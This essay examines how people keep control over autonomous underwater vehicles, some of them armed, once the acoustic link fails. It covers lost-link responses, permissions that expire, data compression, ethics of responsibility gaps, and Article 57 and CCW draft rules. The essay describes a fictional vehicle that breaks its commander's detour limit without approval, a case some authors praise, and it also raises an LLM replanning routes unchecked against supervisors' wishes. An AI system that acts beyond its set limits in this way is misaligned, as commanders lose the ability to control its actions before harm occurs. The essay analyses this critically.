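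No single response to lost contact is safe in every situation. Continuing the mission is often right for a scientific vehicle, since a satellite fault is not a good reason to abandon a survey. Another 2024 script from MBARI has the vehicle surface after three hours, try to communicate for up to 30 minutes, and then dive again even if it has not made contact. Diving again would be dangerous if people ashore were trying to stop the vehicle, for example because divers had entered the area.

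Waiting works when the interruption is short. In a shadow zone, however, the link may not return until the vehicle moves. In a shipping lane, a vehicle waiting near the surface obstructs traffic. An AUV that cannot hover, such as Autosub3, can wait only by circling, which drains the battery it needs for the journey back.

Returning to the starting point brings the vehicle to people who can recover it, provided the way back is still open. Autosub-2 was on its way back in 2004 when it met the ridge of drifting ice. A naval vehicle that returns to its ship may also lead an enemy there. The starting point is not always the nearest safe place, either. On a 60 km crossing beneath ice with open water at both ends, a vehicle that loses contact after 40 km is 20 km from the open water ahead and 40 km from the open water behind.

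In open water, a vehicle can surface to reach satellites for communication and navigation. A February 2024 log published by Rutgers (2024) records that an underwater glider, which moves by changing its buoyancy, surfaced because of "no comms for a while". Under ice, the same response can trap a vehicle. According to ITGC, a research programme on Thwaites Glacier, Ran's last mission was under the nearby Dotson Ice Shelf, where rising would only have brought the vehicle up against the ice. In busy waters, a vehicle can surface beneath a ship, and in wartime an enemy may see it.

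Shutting down prevents a machine from doing more harm with its motors, tools or weapons, but the stopped machine becomes an obstacle. Reuters reported that during a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as immobile and adrift. Reuters does not attribute the accident to a lost link, but a boat that shut down on losing contact would be just as exposed to a collision. Under water, a vehicle without power floats up, drifts or sinks, depending on its buoyancy.

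Planners need a different response for each part of the route. Sprague and colleagues note that missions under ice need more complex responses than missions in open ocean.

### Permissions that expire

An operator can give a vehicle permission that lasts until revoked, or permission that expires at a set time unless renewed. Over a good link the two are much alike, because the operator can end either within seconds. When the vehicle cannot receive messages, the first kind stays in force because the order to revoke it never arrives, but the second still ends on time because the vehicle needs only a clock to end it.

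Suppose that at noon an operator allows a vehicle to collect samples. The link fails at 12:10, and at 12:30 the operator decides that the sampling must stop. If the permission lasts until revoked, the vehicle keeps sampling until it finishes the mission or runs out of power. If the permission lasts two hours, the vehicle stops at 14:00. The operator still cannot stop the sampling for an hour and a half, but knew at noon that it could last no longer than two hours.

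Some control software already sets a time limit on single movements. LSTS, an underwater robotics laboratory in Porto, defines a "Goto" command that sends a vehicle to a given position. Each command must include a timeout, the number of seconds the vehicle may spend carrying it out. The message format allows a maximum of 65,535 seconds, or about 18 hours. An operator could put the same kind of limit on a broader permission, such as permission to take samples or use a weapon.

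With a shorter permission, a cut-off vehicle stops sooner, but outages interrupt useful work more often. If an operator tries to renew a two-hour permission every 20 minutes, and 30 per cent of messages go missing at random, all six attempts will fail about once in 1,400 times. Failure is more likely if messages are lost in long outages rather than at random. A naval vehicle can still receive renewals while it is not transmitting.

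If permission expires unless the operator renews it, an enemy can end the mission by jamming the link. If permission lasts until revoked, jamming stops the operator from recalling the vehicle. A navy that expects jamming has to decide which of these risks it would rather accept.

When a vehicle's permission to sample or attack expires, it must still be able to get home, so it should keep permission to navigate, avoid collisions and surface where that is safe. A fixed end time is safer than a countdown, which might start again if the computer restarts. A person has to renew the permission deliberately. If a computer on shore renews it automatically, the permission lasts for as long as the link works, whether or not anyone is paying attention.

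### Getting more from a thin link

A renewal is more meaningful if the operator knows what the vehicle has been doing. On a link of a few hundred bits per second, the operator's knowledge depends on which data the vehicle omits. The compression method described earlier, in which a vehicle reports its track only when it changes course, can also be used for other measurements. Hamilton and colleagues explain that the vehicle sends a priority message when its data differ from the prediction, and otherwise only confirms its arrival at each checkpoint. Without those confirmations, the operator could not tell a vehicle that had sunk from one with nothing to report.

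Messages still compete for the link. Schneider (2013), in *Advances in Integrating Autonomy with Acoustic Communications for Intelligent Networks*, ranks each type of message by a simple formula:

priority = importance × time since the last message of that type ÷ lifetime

A message's lifetime is how long it remains worth sending, after which the software deletes it. In Schneider's example, a position report has an importance of 1 and a lifetime of 1,000 seconds, while an event report has an importance of 2 and a lifetime of 2,000 seconds. The formula stops one type of message from taking up the whole link, but it can delay a second alarm. If the vehicle sent its last event report 100 seconds ago and its last position report 300 seconds ago, a new event report has a priority of 0.1 and a routine position report has a priority of 0.3, so the position report goes first. A supervisor who needs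 to hear about every fault would want fault reports to bypass the queue.

Schneider compared the formula with simpler rules in a simulation of 100 messages. The formula did best when the link was overloaded and operators cared most about message types they had not received recently. When they cared less about variety, sending the most important type first did better.

Messages can also be much shorter if both ends agree beforehand on which values are possible. A number between a minimum and a maximum needs

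bits = log₂((maximum − minimum) × 10^decimals + 1), rounded up

Schneider gives 25 to 40 as the range of salinity in the world's oceans. A reading to one decimal place then has 151 possible values, which fit into 8 bits instead of the 32 that computers often use. For positions, Schneider's software predicts the vehicle's movement at both ends of the link and sends only the difference between the predicted and actual movement. On recorded data, this made position reports more than 90 per cent smaller than they would be as 32-bit numbers. Schneider also installed the method on a working vehicle.

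Images need stricter selection. At 1 kilobit per second, an extract of 64 by 64 pixels with 16 shades of grey takes about 16 seconds to send, while a full sonar image takes more than two hours. MIT's *Human-machine teaming dives underwater* describes a project at its Lincoln Laboratory to let an AUV and a diver work together. Software on the AUV classifies objects in camera and sonar images. When a classification is uncertain, the software is meant to send the diver a small part of the image with a suggested label, such as "tyre". The diver could confirm the label or direct the software to another part of the image.

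Madeline Miller's team tested the AUV off New Hampshire and on the Charles River in Boston, using boats in place of divers, and then with divers in the Great Lakes. The divers carried a tube-shaped device with a depth sensor, a motion sensor and an acoustic modem that measured the distance to the AUV. They had no way to answer the AUV's questions, so these trials did not test the exchange that the idea depends on. The navigation method had worked with kayaks in calm water, using only the distance between diver and vehicle. It failed in ocean currents, and the team found that the diver needed more sensors. MIT gives no figures for how accurately the software classified objects.

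The vehicle could still save a great deal of time by querying its supervisor only about uncertain classifications. At about two minutes per exchange, as in the earlier example at 10 km, queries about 200 objects would take nearly seven hours, while queries about the 20 least certain would take 41 minutes. However, software can be wrong even when its confidence is high. The armed AUV that could not hear a drifting fishing boat would not have sent a query about it. If the vehicle also sent ten randomly chosen high-confidence classifications, which would take another 20 minutes, the supervisor would have some chance of noticing such mistakes.

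Vehicles can also move to improve the link. Hamilton and colleagues calculated that at one place in the North Sea, warm surface water in July would bend sound downwards and limit a link to between 1 and 1.8 km, depending on depth. In January most links would reach further. Schneider's software uses similar calculations on board to choose a better depth. Schneider warns that improving the link has to be weighed against the vehicle's task, or the vehicle could spend the whole mission communicating useless data.

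When there is too much data to send by sound, another vehicle, called a data mule, can carry it. At 3 knots, a mule takes 1 hour and 48 minutes to travel 10 km. For one sonar image, that is only slightly faster than the acoustic link, but the mule could carry a hundred images in the same time and load them over an optical link in under two minutes.

Even a link that is far too slow for images can help to keep an underwater vehicle inside its limits. In January 2019, Hamilton and colleagues tested an adaptive network of three AUVs, each less than a metre long, in Loch Ness. Two floated at the surface, where they could receive satellite positions, and moved back if they drifted out of a circle 70 m in radius. The third travelled twice around a square at a depth of 5 m and calculated its distance to the others from a little extra data in the vehicles' ordinary messages. When it surfaced, its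 estimate of its own position was wrong by about 7 m. Without the acoustic distances, the error would have been about 87 m. The modem for this type of vehicle carries only 463 bits per second over about 3 km, according to UST Media. The test was a single run in a lake, with fixed rules for moving the surface vehicles.

### Position errors, software faults and surprises

The software enforces an area limit using its estimate of the vehicle's position, which may be wrong. Satellite navigation does not work under water, so an AUV usually estimates its position from its speed, heading and elapsed time. An undetected current of 0.2 knots would put that estimate off by 4.4 km after twelve hours. To be sure of staying inside a square 20 km across, the AUV would have to keep its estimated position at least 4.4 km from every edge, which would leave a square about 11 km across, less than a third of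 the original area.

A Doppler velocity log, a sonar that measures speed over the seabed, can detect such a current, but only while the seabed is within range. In tests reported in *AquaWAM* (2026), an AI control system called U0 completed 87.5 per cent of its navigation tasks with this instrument working and only 45.6 per cent when it failed. The new system, AquaWAM, completed 93.8 per cent without the instrument by estimating its position from its own movement. Given the same estimates, U0 completed 96.9 per cent. But after the failure, AquaWAM succeeded in only 7.5 per cent of attempts to carry an object 2.9 m. Estimates that are good enough to get a vehicle home may therefore be too poor for precise work.

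Emergency instructions are also software and can fail when the link is lost. In August 2010, a US Navy uncrewed helicopter, the MQ-8B Fire Scout, lost its link about 75 minutes after take-off. It was programmed to return to base but instead flew 32 km in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace near Washington (FlightGlobal, 2010). Operators regained control through another ground station, and the Navy found a software fault. The fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by then, but ordinary flying does little to test instructions that run only when the link fails. To find such faults, engineers have to cut the link deliberately at many points in a mission.

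Unforeseen events are harder to test for, because someone has to think of the test. Newer software is designed to work out a response on board. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment with a vehicle missing its lower rudder. When the vehicle strayed from its route, a large language model planned a new one with wider turns and a lower speed. A separate program checked that the vehicle could physically follow the new route, and the vehicle completed the mission and returned.

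The experiment shows that a vehicle can sometimes recover from damage without a prepared response, but its designers had thought to test it without a rudder. The program checked whether the vehicle could follow the route, but not whether its supervisor would have wanted it to go there. If a vehicle can invent new routes, its supervisor has more to foresee, unless each new route must stay within the limits set before departure.

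## Whether control can survive without a live link

People can decide a great deal before a vehicle loses contact, but writers disagree about whether this counts as controlling it. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, argue that it does not. They are concerned with responsibility gaps, which are harms that seem to call for blame although no one had enough control to deserve it. Their example is an Uber car that ran over a pedestrian while driving itself. Neither its operator nor its designer seemed to have had enough control to be morally responsible.

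The philosopher Robert Sparrow posed the classic version of the problem in 2007, imagining a robot that attacks surrendering soldiers. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) explain that Sparrow thought it irrational to blame the robot, because it cannot suffer a punishment, and unfair to blame a person who had no part in the act. But they point out that Sparrow's robot chooses its own goals, which the military robots of the time did not. An AUV that attacks submarines matching a stored sound does not choose its goals either. If such a machine creates a responsibility gap, the gap must have another cause, such as the distance between the commander and each decision.

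### The argument against control under water

In numbered steps, the argument of Albrecht and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Closing a responsibility gap requires a person who is involved in every ethically weighty decision the machine makes.
2. To be involved, that person needs reliable communication with the machine and the expertise to judge its decisions.
3. Under water, reliable communication is often missing.
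4. People therefore often cannot have meaningful human control over an underwater vehicle.

On this view, a human in the loop meets the standard best, and a human on the loop may be enough when less is at stake. A human in command does not meet the standard, because nobody controls the machine's individual decisions after launch.

Albrecht and colleagues conclude that where avoiding responsibility gaps is essential, as it may be with weapons, using highly autonomous systems is "unjustifiable on ethical grounds". In such cases, they say, people should use AI only to support their own decisions or to take over the less ethically critical parts of a task. Where the ethical demands are lower and people can demonstrate sufficient safety, other forms of oversight may be enough. Albrecht and colleagues cite European Commission guidelines that call for more testing and stricter governance when there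 is less human oversight, but they do not say how low the risk must be.

Autosub3 would probably qualify for this exception, since its owner was mainly risking its own vehicle. Some unarmed missions would not qualify. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) notes that a fleet of uncrewed underwater vehicles might damage a protected reef or stray into another country's waters.

The recommended alternatives to operator approval are of little use when a vehicle is out of contact. A commander needs a link to take advice from the vehicle's AI or share a task with it, just as an operator needs one to approve its actions. The practical advice for armed underwater vehicles is therefore to keep them in contact or not to send them.

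Albrecht and colleagues also make an argument that would apply even with a perfect link. People build highly autonomous machines to be faster, more accurate or safer than a human operator. An operator who properly checks every decision takes away those benefits, and cannot check properly while keeping pace with the machine. This is convincing for missile defence, where there are only seconds to respond, but less so for an underwater patrol, whose main benefit is that it can last many hours without a crew. The patrol would lose some targets while waiting two minutes for an approval, but it would still be worthwhile.

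### Answering for a decision made earlier

People are often held responsible for effects that occur long after they have acted. If a farmer lights a fire in a field and goes home, and the fire burns down a neighbour's barn that night, the fact that nobody was there to control it does not excuse the farmer.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, applies similar reasoning to command. A US Navy captain can lose command over a negligent collision that happened while the captain was asleep. In the same way, a commander who authorises a machine to attack certain types of target within set limits delegates the execution but remains responsible. Filler adds that commanders must reasonably foresee a weapon's effects and may not use one they cannot reliably understand in the circumstances.

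The comparison with the captain is imperfect. A sleeping captain has left an officer on the bridge who can see the other ship and turn away, and who can share the blame if they don't. A silent AUV has nobody in that position. Losing command is also a consequence of holding an office, and a navy can impose it without deciding how much moral blame the captain deserves.

Miller (2025) argues more directly for holding commanders responsible. Officials who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it causes. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller still wants to prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop, so a navy can't justify using one just by showing that someone would be to blame for the harm.

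Sparrow objected that officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control", in words quoted by Danaher (2017) in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*. This is a strong objection if the officer is supposed to have chosen the particular harm, but less so if the officer accepted a known risk. Suppose tests show that an armed vehicle fails to hear one fishing boat's engine in 100, and an officer approves 100 patrols. If each patrol finds a target with one such boat above it, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

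1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The officer could not have known which boat the vehicle would miss, but chose to take a risk that was more likely than not to end in a wrongful attack. An officer who knew these figures can be held responsible for that choice.

Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high military or political standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the robots do, even without any causal connection to it. The officer would not even need to know the figures. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, but argue that informed consent makes it fair. The agreement does ensure that someone will answer for the harm, and people who expect to be punished have a reason to be careful. But signing it does not help the officer understand the machine, so it protects a fishing crew only if it leads to better tests or stricter limits.

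Albrecht and colleagues call meaningful human control the only answer to responsibility gaps developed so far, and do not discuss this proposal. Their requirement that a person be involved in every important decision is too strong, because someone who understands a specific risk and accepts it beforehand can also deserve the blame if the harm occurs.

### How much communication a person needs

Albrecht and colleagues describe a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every "decision cycle". An AUV's software goes through a great many of these cycles, mostly for matters such as small depth corrections. On the twelve-hour armed patrol described earlier, the decision that most clearly needs a person is whether to attack. At 10 km, over a 1 kilobit per second link, one exchange about that decision would take roughly two minutes, or 0.3 per cent of the patrol.

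Nobody knows in advance when those two minutes will be, so either the link must be working when the submarine appears or the vehicle must hold fire until it works again. With a rule of "no reply, no attack", even an intermittent link can keep a person involved in every attack, but some submarines will escape.

How much communication a person needs also depends on who has the missing information. Someone ashore who had seen the drifting fishing boat on radar could have saved it by sending a 64-bit order to hold fire.

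The crew on board a surface ship notices unusual sounds, vibrations and the way the ship responds to the sea, much of which present sensors cannot fully record. Albrecht and colleagues write that a remote operator without this information may still be able to intervene meaningfully, though possibly less safely. If so, an operator with a slow acoustic link may also have some control over an underwater vehicle, which is consistent with Miller's treatment of control as a matter of degree.

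### Short range, long range and chosen silence

Reliable communication is often possible under water at short range. Over 1 km, a good acoustic modem can carry 100 kilobits per second. Sending a 10-kilobyte report, giving the operator 30 seconds to think and returning the reply would take about 32 seconds in all. Echoes and noise can make the link much worse, but a person could often approve individual actions at this distance.

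At 100 km and 100 bits per second, the same exchange takes about 16 minutes. That is too slow for most decisions about a moving target, but fast enough to decide whether a survey vehicle should sample a reef later in the day. Albrecht and colleagues are therefore right about urgent decisions at long range, and about places that no message reaches, such as the far end of an ice cavity.

A navy may order its vehicle to stay silent even when the water could carry a message. Someone has decided that hiding the vehicle matters more than letting it transmit for guidance. That person can answer for the decision and make exceptions to it. For example, the orders could permit the vehicle to transmit, or require it to break off and leave, if it meets a situation they do not otherwise cover.

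Devitt gives an example in which this choice is difficult. An autonomous vessel on a military mission passes a stranded vessel with Australian citizens aboard. It could help them, but doing so might reveal its position. If the commander has given no instruction for this case, the autonomous vessel will probably continue on its way. Devitt argues that commanders must take responsibility for both the actions and the omissions of their machines.

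### Three ways to decide in advance

Devitt proposes an advance control directive, modelled on the medical documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) adapts mission command, a military practice in which the commander sets a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates choose the method. Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) for "meaningful human certification", in which people approve both the targets and the weapon beforehand.

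| Proposal | What a person decides | When | Evidence that the decision covered an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance control directive | What the vehicle may do in which situations, and at what risk | Before departure, after rehearsals in simulation | The directive describes the situation, and the vehicle's log shows that it recognised it |
| Meaningful human command | The purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk | Before departure, and again whenever there is contact | The orders, and tests of how the vehicle interprets such orders in similar situations |
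| Meaningful human certification | Which targets are legitimate, and whether the weapon can identify them well enough | During design and testing, and when approving a target | Tests in similar conditions, with better results than people achieve |

Devitt designed the directive partly for slow missions, in which nothing happens for hours and a supervisor's attention drifts. Beforehand, the commander works through a sped-up simulation of the voyage with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. The directive then records the conditions for using the vehicle, the types of mission it may carry out, the commander's attitude to risk and who is responsible for each function. During the mission, the vehicle compares what it senses with the situations in the directive and delivers a record of its actions when contact returns.

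A signed directive would also make it harder to evade blame. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that when time passes between an authorisation and an attack, the commander can disclaim knowledge of what the machine did. However, Devitt does not think a signature is enough to establish moral responsibility. A commander could not be morally responsible for the result if they had no way of foreseeing it, or if they received only partial information, chosen to suit somebody's agenda.

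The medical model has a poor record. Devitt cites "a wealth of evidence" that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and discussing every possibility in enough depth is very hard. Devitt replies that planners can limit a machine to a few functions, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. The first reply is good because a vehicle with fewer permitted actions has fewer ways to surprise its commander. The second is less reassuring. People often change their minds because they have learned something, and a commander who learns something while the link is down cannot send the vehicle new instructions.

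### Command when the limits give way

Under Devitt's directive, the vehicle takes actions that people have approved for particular situations. Hepworth and colleagues would give the machine more freedom by letting it choose an action that nobody listed, provided the action serves the commander's intent.

They illustrate this with a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this but has no signal. It takes the detour anyway, and is already partway round when the commander receives the message and approves.

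Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show. On an hour's journey, the detour exceeds the limit by just over a minute, and waiting could have cost the soldier's life. But the commander approved the detour too late to affect the decision. The limit also stopped working when the link failed, whereas a permission that expires becomes stricter. If an armed AUV had the same freedom to exceed its limits, its commander might learn of an attack only after people had died.

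Unlike a human subordinate, a vehicle that exceeds an order cannot explain the decision or take the blame for it. Unless the commander takes on the share of responsibility that the subordinate would have had, nobody does.

Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of an accountability gap, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. Tracing that chain identifies the people who took part, but it does not show that any of them knew enough to deserve blame for a particular death.

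The word "command" can therefore hide a loss of control, but it doesn't always. *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*, by Liivoja and Massingham, examines the legal idea that military units must be under command. In a passage that Devitt quotes, they and a co-author argue that a device can be under command even when the responsible person is distant in space and time, as long as an identifiable person directs its activities and is accountable for them. A vehicle that keeps to its commander's limits while out of contact could qualify. It is harder to say that the commander directs a vehicle that may set those limits aside whenever it cannot get an answer.

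*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on drone swarms in emergencies, suggests a stricter division of labour in which people control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and any morally significant classifications, but not every movement. A commander can set the purpose and boundaries of an underwater patrol before departure. But if a person must also confirm that a sound is an enemy submarine, the vehicle needs a link before it fires.

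### What certification can cover

Cummings doubts that a person at the controls offers much protection. In 1994, American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. People were in control throughout, and one investigation counted 130 human errors. Cummings concludes that the most meaningful decision is the one people make beforehand, without time pressure, about which targets to attack and under what conditions.

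People can get that decision wrong too. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The weapon worked as intended, but planners had supplied the wrong coordinates for the target, a warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings accepts that planners make such mistakes, but argues that it is at least clear who is accountable.

Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already passes the test for fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings and bridges. For moving targets, a weapon would have to prove significantly better than people at identifying the target and responding to unexpected events. The submarine-hunting patrol is in this harder category because the submarine and the boats above it both move.

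Cummings wrote in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test such systems for unforeseen conditions. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but a better average score does not show how a system will respond to something its tests did not include. "Better than a human" may also be too low a standard. A sonar operator on a crewed submarine, listening for engines, could miss a drifting boat as the AUV did, so the AUV could match or beat human performance and still kill the fishing crew.

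Filler warns that commanders may treat a certificate as a replacement for judgement. Software trained in cities might classify behaviour as hostile when it is ordinary in the countryside. In Filler's view, the machine has then worked as designed, and the failure lies with the person who relied on its certificate in the wrong place.

### Blame for people who could do nothing

Deciding in advance can also put blame on the wrong person. Devitt borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not really control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. During a silent patrol, that person might be the duty officer ashore.

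*Crisis Governance at the Joints* gives the example of an operator blamed for approving a casualty's medical priority without any way to check it. It recommends logging both what the operator could see at the time and what the operator decided. For an underwater vehicle, the log should also record when the operator could not send a command.

Such logs would protect junior staff from some unfair accusations. Filler describes how senior leaders can benefit from claiming that they had too little knowledge or control, which shifts the blame to operators. But the commander who signs a directive may also take the blame for a failure they had little control over, if superiors chose the vehicle, set the deadline and left no time for proper tests. The logs would need to include the superiors' decisions as well.

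### A foreseen and an unforeseen encounter

Suppose the armed AUV makes two attacks during the same twelve-hour silence, and each kills a fishing crew. In the third hour, it attacks a submarine beneath a boat whose engine is running. Tests had shown that the vehicle fails to detect one running engine in 100, and the commander had accepted that risk in writing. In the ninth hour, it attacks another submarine beneath a boat drifting with its engine off. Neither the directive nor the tests had covered drifting boats.

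There was no live link in the third hour, but the commander should clearly answer for the deaths, because he or she knew of this danger and chose to accept it. Albrecht and colleagues would still deny that the commander had meaningful human control, because nobody was involved in the individual attack. By their own definition, however, there is no responsibility gap, since others can justifiably blame the commander. The remaining dispute is whether anyone should accept a 1 per cent risk of this kind, which a commander with a perfect link might also have to decide.

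The two sides disagree more deeply about the ninth hour. The commander or the testers probably should have known that fishing boats sometimes drift with their engines off, since this is ordinary for a fishing boat. If so, they were negligent and can be blamed. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, Devitt's conditions would clear the commander of responsibility for these deaths. Miller would still blame officials who knew that the weapon was generally unpredictable, and Champagne and Tonkens would hold responsible whoever had agreed to answer for everything. Albrecht and colleagues would see the case as a reason not to have sent the vehicle.

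Albrecht and colleagues have the stronger position on truly unforeseeable events. A commander who accepts "whatever may happen" has made a much less informed decision than one who accepts a tested risk of one in 100, so it is less fair to treat the resulting deaths as the first commander's choice.

Even so, a live link alone would not have saved the second crew. An operator who did not know about their boat would probably have approved the attack and then taken the blame for it.

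## What the law of war asks of weapons out of contact

No binding treaty uses the term "meaningful human control", but a commander who sends an armed vehicle out of contact must obey the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which applies whatever the technology. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to check their target and spare civilians.

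A lawyer applying these rules asks what the people responsible knew, or could reasonably have found out, when they decided. An attack that kills a fishing crew is therefore not automatically unlawful. On the silent twelve-hour patrol described earlier, the submarine was a lawful target. Nine hours before the vehicle fired, the commander had to judge how likely it was to attack a submarine with a fishing boat above it, and whether the deaths would be excessive.

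### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duty of precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must first do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. After that decision, Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

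The article does not specify to whom this must become apparent, or whether the attacker must keep a way of finding out, so it can be read in two ways.

On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only when a reason to do so becomes apparent to someone who can act on it. Armed forces have always used weapons that they cannot call back, and nobody thinks that firing an artillery shell breaches Article 57 because the shell cannot turn round. The Red Cross's study of customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend. On this reading, a commander without a link breaks no rule by failing to stop the attack, and its legality depends on whether the launch was lawful.

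On a broad reading, attackers cannot escape the duty by choosing a weapon that cannot receive orders. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. Attackers must therefore keep any feasible means of learning that an attack should stop and of stopping it, unless they have a good reason to give it up.

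Suppose that in the ninth hour someone ashore learns that a fishing boat is drifting above the submarine, but cannot contact the vehicle. On the narrow reading, nobody has breached Article 57(2)(b), because nobody could act. On the broad reading, the navy breached it before departure if it could have fitted a receiver and made the vehicle listen for a recall at set times. Since listening makes no noise, staying hidden would be a weak excuse for not doing so. If nobody knows about the boat, there is no breach on either reading, because nothing became apparent, and the remaining question is whether the commander should have foreseen the danger.

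The vehicle's own sensors might also detect a danger. Software cannot owe a legal duty, but a commander can prepare for the duty by setting the vehicle to hold fire when it detects the sound of a fishing boat's engine. A commander who left out that instruction, knowing that the vehicle could detect engines, would be hard to defend on either reading.

The narrow reading fits the words of Article 57(2)(b) better, but the broad reading is more convincing for Article 57 as a whole, because the duty to choose weapons carefully applies before launch, when the commander still has alternatives. Under the broad reading, a mission out of contact can still be lawful. It is easier to justify where the water or the enemy makes a link infeasible, where the mission is short, and where few civilians go.

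Lawyers can also disagree about when the attack begins. If it begins at launch, one human judgement covers all twelve hours, and the duty to cancel applies throughout. If it begins when the vehicle fires, the duties to verify the target and weigh the harm apply in the ninth hour, when no person can carry them out. Moyes's argument, described earlier, that people must judge each attack supports the later starting point.

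Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, the protocol's detailed rules on attacks cover sea warfare only where it may affect civilians on land. For other operations at sea, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions". However, the San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, contains a duty to cancel or suspend an attack similar to the one in the protocol. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, so customary law applies to them instead.

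### The draft of December 2025

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on "elements" of a possible new instrument. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates about the problem that a lost link creates. His questions, reported in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, included whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control before then.

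The 18 December draft of the *Rolling text* (2025), from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), allows for control in advance. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but never mentions communication with the weapon. The draft was not binding, and the group's agreement on each part was provisional until it agreed on everything.

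Its firmest clause on this subject prohibits using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". An operator with a good link can improve a poor forecast during the mission, but without one the forecast and the limits must be good enough at launch. The same AUV could therefore be lawful in an empty stretch of ocean and unlawful in a fishing ground. On the patrol, the commander could not properly anticipate the vehicle's effects if nobody had tested how it responded to boats with their engines off.

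The other clauses on contact are weaker, because they only give examples of measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. One is to restrict the scale of an operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of autonomous engagements. The draft gives no figures. The patrol had limits on the first three but no cap on attacks. In the earlier example of two attacks during one period without contact, a cap of one would have saved the second fishing crew. The cap covers only autonomous engagements, so the vehicle could still send an operator a request to attack again once it regained contact.

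A related clause would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why the type of object matters, using the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries them, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A warship is military by nature, so its status does not change like this. The distinction matters more the longer a weapon is out of contact, though it did not protect the fishing boat, which was not the target.

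The draft would also have states ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A vehicle would need human approval to search a larger area, and without a reply it would have to stay inside its old limits or stop. This would rule out the kind of initiative that Hepworth and colleagues admired in their fictional ambulance, at least where the change is significant. The draft does not define "significantly". A detour around a wreck is probably not significant, but adding a second type of submarine to the target list surely is.

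### What "and/or" permits

The remaining clause recommends that states ensure people can deactivate an autonomous weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapon has a built-in way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Taken literally, the clause lets a state choose either feature or both.

The "or" permits a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as it has a mechanism for disabling itself, so the silent patrol would need no link to satisfy this clause. A weapon with a remote stop command and no timer would also satisfy it, but only while the link works, because without the link nobody can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner. Of the two, only a built-in mechanism works throughout for a vehicle that will be out of contact for hours.

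Deactivation by remote command and deactivation by timer protect against different things. If a ceasefire begins in the sixth hour, an operator with a link can stop the vehicle within minutes, while a twelve-hour timer leaves it able to attack for another six hours. But the timer guarantees an end that the commander knows in advance, like the expiring permissions described earlier, and it still works if the modem breaks or an enemy jams the signal.

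"Timely" applies only to the first half of the clause, so the draft sets no deadline for a weapon to deactivate itself. An older CCW protocol on land mines defines self-deactivation as becoming inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, is exhausted. If states adopted that definition, almost any battery-powered AUV would eventually qualify, whether its battery lasted twelve hours or several months. The clause offers real protection only when combined with the clause on duration.

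### What survived in September 2026

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026, its deadline for agreement. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) also lists a draft from 7 July and a revised draft from 3 September.

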